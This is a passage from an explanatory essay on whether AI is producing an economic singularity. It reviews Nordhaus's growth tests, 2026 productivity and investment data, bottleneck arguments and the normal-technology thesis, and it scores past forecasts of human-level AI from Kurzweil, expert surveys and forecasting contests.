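| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | The annual fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
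| Information capital's share of all capital rises towards 100% | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to the level at which growth took off in his simulation, when capital received about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, while the information share would take more than a century. He was cautious about the rise in capital's share because it might come from housing or measurement errors rather than computers.

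Nordhaus (2021) later published the study in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises that version's result as no singularity before 2100 and raises the question of whether the tests are a good check on forecasts of AI.

The economic statistics are a good check on whether an economic singularity had started by 2014. They are much weaker as forecasts, because extrapolating from them assumes that machines will go on replacing labour about as easily as they did in the past. A machine that could do a person's whole job would raise the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, and the old trend would no longer apply.

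Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of the productivity coming out of Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology. If it made airlines more efficient, for example, the gain would appear in the statistics for airlines. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Even if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in that part of the economy by 10 percentage points a year, he wrote, the error for the whole economy would be only 0.025 points. But 2.5 per cent of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. An error of that size would matter in a debate about why productivity growth had slowed, but it is far too small to conceal the growth expected from a singularity.

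### The same signs in 2026

Nordhaus hoped that economists would keep updating his tests. The result of the productivity test has hardly changed. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, which is good by recent standards. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. By that measure, productivity grew by 0.07 per cent.

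Economists at the Federal Reserve Board also doubt that AI explains the recent rise in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that the rise mostly began before businesses were using generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

They also report rising prices for memory chips and some other goods that data centres need, because demand has outstripped production. In Nordhaus's model, the prices of capital goods should instead fall faster and faster. The comparison is imperfect, since a chip can cost more while the AI work it does gets cheaper, but it suggests that physical supply still limits how fast information capital can grow.

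Investment data fit the singularity hypothesis better. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them has reached about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Other private investment has meanwhile fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP. If this continues, information capital will become a larger share of total capital much sooner than Nordhaus's extrapolation implied.

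Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how this spending has affected GDP. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. But he assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to US output, so he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The rise in share prices that came with the construction boom made some people richer and more willing to spend, which brought his estimate of the total to about 0.6 per cent.

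These figures cover the building of data centres, not what the computers in them do. Construction adds to GDP while it is under way, whether or not anyone ever uses the finished data centres. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

Furman is fairly optimistic about what comes next, but not on the scale of a singularity. In July, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, quoted him as expecting US productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. In his view, most businesses were not using AI on a large scale, and some had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use it and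 had not yet succeeded. Perhaps a tenth had worked it out and gained a lot.

The employment data also look fairly normal. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects, including some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Furman estimated that the boom in data centres and share prices had lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, in an economy that the Federal Reserve already considered at full employment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that even though AI can read scans, hospitals now want more radiologists because each one can get through more scans.

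### The bottleneck argument

Many growth economists expect the effect of AI to stay modest for a long time even if the technology keeps improving quickly. They draw on William Baumol's 1967 observation that the sectors that improve fastest often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that it now accounts for a small part of GDP, while services that are hard to speed up account for more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied this idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

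In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each unit of output needs one day of desk work and one day of hands-on work. Fifty people do each, so the economy produces 50 units a day. If AI makes desk work ten times as fast, about nine workers can do it while the other 91 do hands-on work, and output rises to about 91. If AI makes desk work instant and free, all 100 people do hands-on work and output doubles to 100, but no further improvement in AI can raise it. If the desk workers couldn't learn hands-on work, output would stay at 50.

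If a fraction s of the work can't be sped up and the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/s. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the remaining tenth of a research process. The last column shows the annual growth that AI would add if the economy took twenty years to reach this maximum.

| Work that AI can't speed up | Largest possible rise in output | Added growth per year |
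|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5 times | 8.4% |
| 10% | 10 times | 12% |
| 2% | 50 times | 22% |

Growth of 20 per cent a year for twenty years would multiply output by 38. If AI were the only source of that growth, it would have to be able to do more than 97 per cent of today's work. Jones likewise writes that faster growth requires people to automate "the vast majority" of the weak links. He adds that people today have access to 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

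Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can often substitute one thing for another. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 US industries and found that the drag Baumol described was small if consumers were flexible enough or if workers and capital could move freely between industries. Even so, they found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which is far below 20 per cent.

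### When machines can do all the work

Those who expect explosive growth mostly accept this arithmetic but reply that it stops applying once machines can do every task. The limit of 1/s exists only while s is above zero, and if AI systems and robots can replace any worker, the economy can manufacture its own labour. Nothing then constrains Nordhaus's supply-side mechanism or the loop between output and ideas that Roodman and Davidson described. The reward for automating the remaining bottlenecks also keeps rising, because as other work gets cheaper, the few tasks that still need people account for a growing share of total costs.

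Jones agrees that automating intelligence could well make growth accelerate. The dispute is therefore mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last few per cent of tasks, and the forecasts differ widely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used automation's past contribution to growth to project its future contribution. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their paper suggests that AI might raise output by 4 per cent by 2040, with a growth explosion detectable some time after 2100. Their fastest scenario, in which every technology improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches annual growth of 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Jones, predicts at least 30 per cent by the same year, because its author expects automation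 to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Past growth can't settle this, since no earlier technology could replace people at everything. Mathematical proofs are only indirect evidence, because much of the remaining work is physical or requires someone to take legal responsibility. Better evidence would be the share of work, measured by wages, that businesses can hand over entirely to AI, and how quickly that share is growing.

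*Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out that AI could transform whole sectors and greatly raise living standards while total GDP grows slowly. The 4 per cent projection for output therefore does not measure how much life will have changed by 2040.

### Quiggin's review, twenty-one years later

Ten years before Nordhaus, the Australian economist John Quiggin used nearly the same reasoning in his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. After reading a discussion of AI and growth in October 2026, he republished the review with a new introduction as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

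The original, *Singularity draft review* (2005), which he posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q, describes two possible futures for cheap computing. In one, computers do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth gradually falls to zero. In the other, digital technology takes over more and more of the economy, and each part it takes over starts to improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990.

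The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation. As the price of computing falls, spending on it rises as a share of the economy if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Growth continues at around 3 per cent only if the elasticity stays very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He concluded that the singularity was "still best considered as science fiction", but he didn't rule out unprecedented growth and thought that even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

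The subtitle of Quiggin's post has proved less accurate than its economics. Twenty years could still be right if "superhuman" means better than people at everything, but in parts of mathematics superhuman AI is not that far away. Within six weeks of the post, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, two problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The comparison with fusion also fails, because AI companies have large and fast-growing sales, while fusion power stations don't yet sell electricity.

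His elasticity test now gives some support to the more dramatic future. AI work has become much cheaper, and spending on the computers that do it has risen as a share of GDP, as it should if the elasticity is above one. But much of that spending is based on expected future demand, and the share will fall again if that demand doesn't come.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They also reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

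*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from the development of applications and from adoption, each of which has its own pace. In Narayanan's slides of the same name for a World Bank conference, large language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is an application, and individuals using it to make simple apps are an example of early adoption. In the last stage, organisations, laws and habits adapt to what the technology makes possible. Better models speed up the first stage but can do little to speed up the last. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better equipment exists and the cost of not using it is enormous.

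*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but almost a year after the first release fewer than 1 per cent did so on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

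Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and adoption has grown quickly since. But in mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues reported that most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all. The strongest objection is that future AI may spread faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes both the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the claim that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. An office needs years to reorganise around a tool that only some of its staff understand, but it might need far less time to take on an AI system that can learn the job as a new employee would.

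As a forecast, the normal-technology thesis has some of the same weaknesses as the singularity claim. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a prescription as well as a prediction, and admit that many readers find it almost tautological. They argue that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, and they decline to describe the world of 2035. They do make some testable predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other political events.

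### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind AI 2027. The statement grew out of a workshop where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Until then, when AI automates one part of a job or of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within ten years. The economists' arithmetic implies something similar, since the limit on growth disappears only when machines can do all the work.

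The disagreement is about how strong AGI could arise. AI 2027 argues that AI companies could reach it by automating their own research, more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that prediction had proved wrong by the end of 2026, when an internal model at Anthropic found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem. Both sides also thought that AI might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029. AI could well make mathematical discoveries while still failing at such routine tasks, which is one reason why impressive theorems are consistent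 with flat productivity figures.

### What slow adoption can refute

Slow adoption is strong evidence against an economic singularity in 2026. US productivity growth was within its ordinary historical range when Altman said in July that the singularity had begun. Slow adoption is weaker evidence against one in the 2030s. Nordhaus's simulated economy took seventy years to reach explosive growth, and someone looking only at its early growth rates could have concluded that nothing unusual was coming.

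Good's intelligence explosion is a different claim, and the spread of AI through the economy barely tests it. It requires AI to be useful to the people who build AI, but could happen even if hospitals, law firms and airlines didn't change how they work. AI companies employ so few people that their research could speed up tenfold with almost no direct effect on GDP. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic happened while national productivity figures hardly changed.

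The two versions are still connected. Companies fund the next generation of AI with money from customers and from investors who expect customers, so very slow adoption could leave too little money to keep the loop going. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the most capable AI must learn from real use, slow adoption would also hold back the technology. Recent progress in mathematics and programming is poor evidence on this point because computers can check the answers without contact with the outside world, so medicine and management would be better tests.

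Kurzweil's singularity, in which human life changes irreversibly, requires both advanced AI and its widespread adoption, so slow adoption would mostly delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improves itself would face obstacles outside the laboratory. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

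## Evidence from scored predictions, expert surveys and forecasting contests

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work differ by decades. Nobody can check them yet, so people look at how accurate the same forecasters, or similar ones, have been. Kurzweil, for example, has published hundreds of dated predictions, and four sets of graders have scored them, with results ranging from 7 to 86 per cent correct.

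### Four scores for Kurzweil

The highest score, 86 per cent, is Kurzweil's own. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86 per cent combines the first two groups.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He thought this was fair because his predictions were for decades, not years, and because his critics expected the technology to take centuries or never arrive. He applies the same reasoning to his bet with Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, he accepts that Kapor wins the money, but he thinks his vision will have been essentially correct.

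Kurzweil also read some predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly because people wore iPods on their shirts and carried phones in their jacket pockets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and suggested counting each core of a multi-core processor as a computer to reach a dozen.

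Kurzweil has since been quoted making a stronger claim. He told Fortune (2017) that 86 per cent of the predictions were correct and 78 per cent were right "exactly to the year", which matches his own grades. But AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that 86 per cent "were correct to the year", which would include the 12 that were late.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for more neutral graders. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator,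 with very poor self-assessment".

The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a technology blogger who has worked at Google. Luu assessed a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, using the version that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited as evidence for the 86 per cent figure. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could score were right, or 7 of 62 on a more lenient count.

| Who scored | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
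|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | True, or likely to be true within a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Every part true by the date given | 7% |

The gap arose partly because the graders assessed different predictions. Many on Luu's list were for 2019, and Kurzweil did worse on that year. Armstrong had organised a second round of volunteers to rate 105 predictions about 2019. When Luu averaged their ratings for each prediction, 3 came out as "true" and 32 as "false".

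The graders also treated compound predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would have computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He marked a version of this essentially correct, but Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. This choice can greatly change a score. If each prediction has four parts, and each part independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the forecaster would average 60 per cent when each part is graded separately, but about 13 per cent when all four must be right.

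None of the scores accounts for how difficult the predictions were. As one of Armstrong's volunteers noticed, Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, which was wrong, and said local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was right. The volunteers graded these as two predictions, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the intelligent roads did not arrive. Luu found that Kurzweil's hits were mostly safe, such as the wide use of cochlear implants by 2019, which only required a slow existing trend to continue. A fair test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with those of well-informed people in 1999, but nobody collected theirs at the time.

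For the 2009 predictions, the volunteers' 30 to 42 per cent is probably the most useful range, because they had no stake in the result and gave credit for near misses. That is a respectable score for bold predictions made ten years ahead, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that information technology is predictable enough to forecast when the singularity will happen. When he is wrong, he also tends to have expected things too soon. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029, so over 15 years his predicted date became 18 years later.

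Kurzweil is not the only futurist to grade his own forecasts generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reviews his forecasts from the 1990s and judges 66 per cent correct and a further 22 per cent essentially correct. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, uses a stricter standard. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits (48 per cent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and its editors counted them as misses because they hold that a forecast must be open to being wrong about timing.

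### Science-fiction writers as forecasters

Studies of past predictions are easily biased by picking people who are famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing people who had thought carefully about technology but were famous for something else. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century (Karnofsky 2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*).

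Arb's researchers sorted the predictions into three categories: unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky judged Asimov's record the best and Heinlein's the worst. Clarke's hit rate was similar to Asimov's, but his correct predictions were less impressive. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear numerical standard for a "fine" record, so using the word in his title was a judgement call.

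Luu thought the judgement was too generous. Karnofsky left near misses out of his calculation, which raised everyone's score, and Arb noted that most of the predictions were very vague. Arb's scorers marked one passage as unambiguously right, although it was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

Even when Luu counted near misses as failures, all three novelists scored much higher than the professional futurists he had graded, who got 3 to 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because vague predictions are easier to get right. Still, it is some evidence against using "science fiction" to mean "unreliable".

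In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, James Yu (2026) scored stories, rather than their authors, against fifteen features of how AI actually developed, such as learning from human feedback, uneven abilities and the economics of selling it. He gave each story up to five points per feature and combined these into a score out of 100. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first with 65. In it, employees of a software company spend years teaching digital creatures, then look for money to keep them running after the company fails.

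Heinlein did better here than in Arb's study. His 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* came fourth with 61, partly because of a scene about a computer called Mike who wants to understand jokes. Two people separately sort jokes from his files by how funny they are, and he learns from their judgements. This is close to how companies now train language models on human ratings.

The five stories that best match today's AI all scored zero for AI that makes research discoveries, the ability Good's loop depends on. Yu also found no story from before 2017 in which chatbots become widely used first and AI agents that discover new mathematics follow a few years later.

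Yu's ranking measures resemblance to actual AI, which is easier to achieve than prediction. He knew how AI had turned out when he chose the features, and he could search decades of fiction for the closest matches. None of the fiction writers had to commit to a date. Yu agrees with Le Guin that science fiction is descriptive, and he offers the ranking out of curiosity, not as a test of foresight.

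### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Most people who have given a date for human-level AI have done so only once or twice, so nobody can score them individually. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied the predictions as a group instead. They started with a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI that could match people's cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common.

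Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test the Maes–Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict wonderful technologies for the end of their own lives, just in time to be saved by them. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 18 per cent would have done so by chance if the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that point to thirty years after it.

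This is good evidence against the law as they defined it, but not against a looser version in which people prefer dates within their lifetimes. A 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits only the looser version. Kurzweil fits neither very well, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, though he expects people to live much longer.

Armstrong and Sotala found a preference for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up about a third of the predictions. They mentioned a common explanation, that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant to be proved wrong during their career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly close dates could have failed already.

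The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala instead used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said that publishing the data had allowed Katja Grace of AI Impacts to find the mistake.

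When Armstrong redid the comparison for AI Impacts, 54 per cent of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The AGI researchers might have known more, but optimists are also more likely to choose that field.

Famous quotations exaggerate how optimistic researchers used to be. In the early 1970s the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, and they seem to have been more pessimistic than the people who made the six early public statements in the database. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away may therefore come more from journalists' choice of whom to quote than from what researchers believed.

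### How the question changes the answer

Surveys avoid this problem by putting the same question to many people, but the answers depend heavily on its wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

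The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. It compares the forecasts of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events. One question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23 per cent. The first report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists.

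The share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. If everyone is certain that exactly 23 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid", the chance that most will choose it is zero. A critic pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, and the institute corrected the report.

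The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually strictly. The system must outperform 90 per cent of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks that don't involve physical work. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists.

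The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes it sound earlier than it is. An 80 per cent chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that it then happens by 2050, gives only 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date with even odds is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

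Other forecasts are much earlier. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in October 2027, according to jdinkla, a personal web page that collects such dates. The table compares these forecasts and their definitions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a text-based Turing test, does well in a school mathematics exam and learns an old video game | 2027 |
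| Kurzweil, AGI | A computer can do anything a person can | 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Harder tests, including a robot that can assemble a model car | 2033 |
| Grace's survey, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | The strict definition above, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Grace's survey, occupations | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

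Definitions explain a large part of the gap. Metaculus users moved their date by about six years when the test became harder, and the researchers in Grace's survey moved theirs by 69 years when the wording changed. But definitions can't explain all of it, because Kurzweil's date is more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's even though his condition is at least as demanding. Experts who used the same definition also disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

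Measuring more precisely how much of the gap comes from different definitions, rather than disagreement about timing, would require Kurzweil and the heads of AI companies to give dates for the panel's definition. Until they do, a headline that contrasts "AGI by 2027" with "AGI by 2050" partly compares two different events.

Surveys rarely ask directly about the singularity, which is different from AGI. LEAP's closest question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the 2026 survey, experts on average gave an 11 per cent chance that AI will be at level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent. Both groups considered level 8 the most likely. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, both groups had raised their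 estimates, and the superforecasters' rose by about twice as much as the experts'.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

Short-term forecasts are easier to score, and most of the recent ones about AI have been too cautious. The institute's first large contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

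LEAP's forecasters had a similar experience in 2026. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May, they predicted the longest METR time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The horizon was measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts of all three groups were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

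In October, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared how well several groups had forecast about 18 months of AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggested that when these company heads said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

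Todd included his own forecasts, which were faster than most but still too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July.

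The largest errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem was about 2054. One example of such a problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts whom Murphy and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7 per cent by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

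In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody can predict. They distinguished "grind", where more work brings steady progress, from "insight", where progress waits for a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The results of 2026 blur this distinction, because companies obtained the insights by steadily improving general-purpose models. Forecasters who treated famous theorems as a matter of insight alone therefore predicted dates that were far too late.

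Todd's results are useful but cover a single period. AI improved faster from 2024 than before, so anyone who tended to expect fast progress looked accurate on nearly every question. In a slow period the ranking might have been reversed. Mathematics test scores, coding test scores and revenue all rose with the same underlying trend, so ten correct forecasts about them are much weaker evidence of skill than ten about unrelated events. The heads of AI companies also had an advantage over other forecasters, because they see unreleased models and decide what to build next.

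Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. They underestimated what AI could do but not how quickly it would affect the economy, so it would be a mistake to bring all their dates forward by the same amount.

### Grading "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that has become the most widely graded forecast of an intelligence explosion. He argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that an intelligence explosion would probably follow within a couple of years.

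A reader who graded eight of his main predictions two years later found three on track. Models were outperforming college graduates at much office work, the computing power and efficiency behind them had grown about as fast as he predicted, and investment had grown faster. His prediction that open models would fade was wrong, because Chinese developers released some that were only months behind the best American ones. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build it were still unresolved. It was too early to grade the intelligence explosion, which he expected between 2027 and 2029, or superintelligence in the 2030s.

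Graders disagreed about Aschenbrenner's worst miss. In March 2026 an earlier reviewer chose his prediction that AI sales would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, because the most generous estimate was then $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had together passed $100 billion. The prediction came true almost on time if it was about the industry, but it was still a miss if it was about any single company.

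Aschenbrenner deserves credit for making checkable claims, and his record on investment and computing power is impressive. But those trends were already under way in 2024. Nobody can yet grade the two predictions that make the essay a singularity forecast, and his success with the trends supports those predictions only if the trends lead to the outcomes he predicts.

### Near-term skill and one-off events

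A track record is most useful when a person makes many similar forecasts and soon learns the results. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, but checking this takes many forecasts. Even with 69 forecasts, the State of AI Report's 48 per cent hit rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Feedback also helps people improve, and Armstrong and Sotala considered the lack of feedback the main reason to expect poor predictions of human-level AI.

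Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Luu quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, as saying that the accuracy of the experts he studied fell towards chance about five years out. Luu thinks people with deep knowledge of a technology can see further, because predicting that computers will keep getting smaller is easier than predicting a revolution. Such knowledge may help in forecasting the cost of computing in 2035, but it helps less with the singularity, which is supposed to break with earlier trends.

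The singularity can happen only once, if it happens at all, so nobody can have a track record of predicting it. Past failures, such as Good's guess of 1978, are a reason to distrust confident predictions of a date, but they don't show that the event will never happen, just as failed predictions of powered flight before 1903 didn't show that it was impossible.

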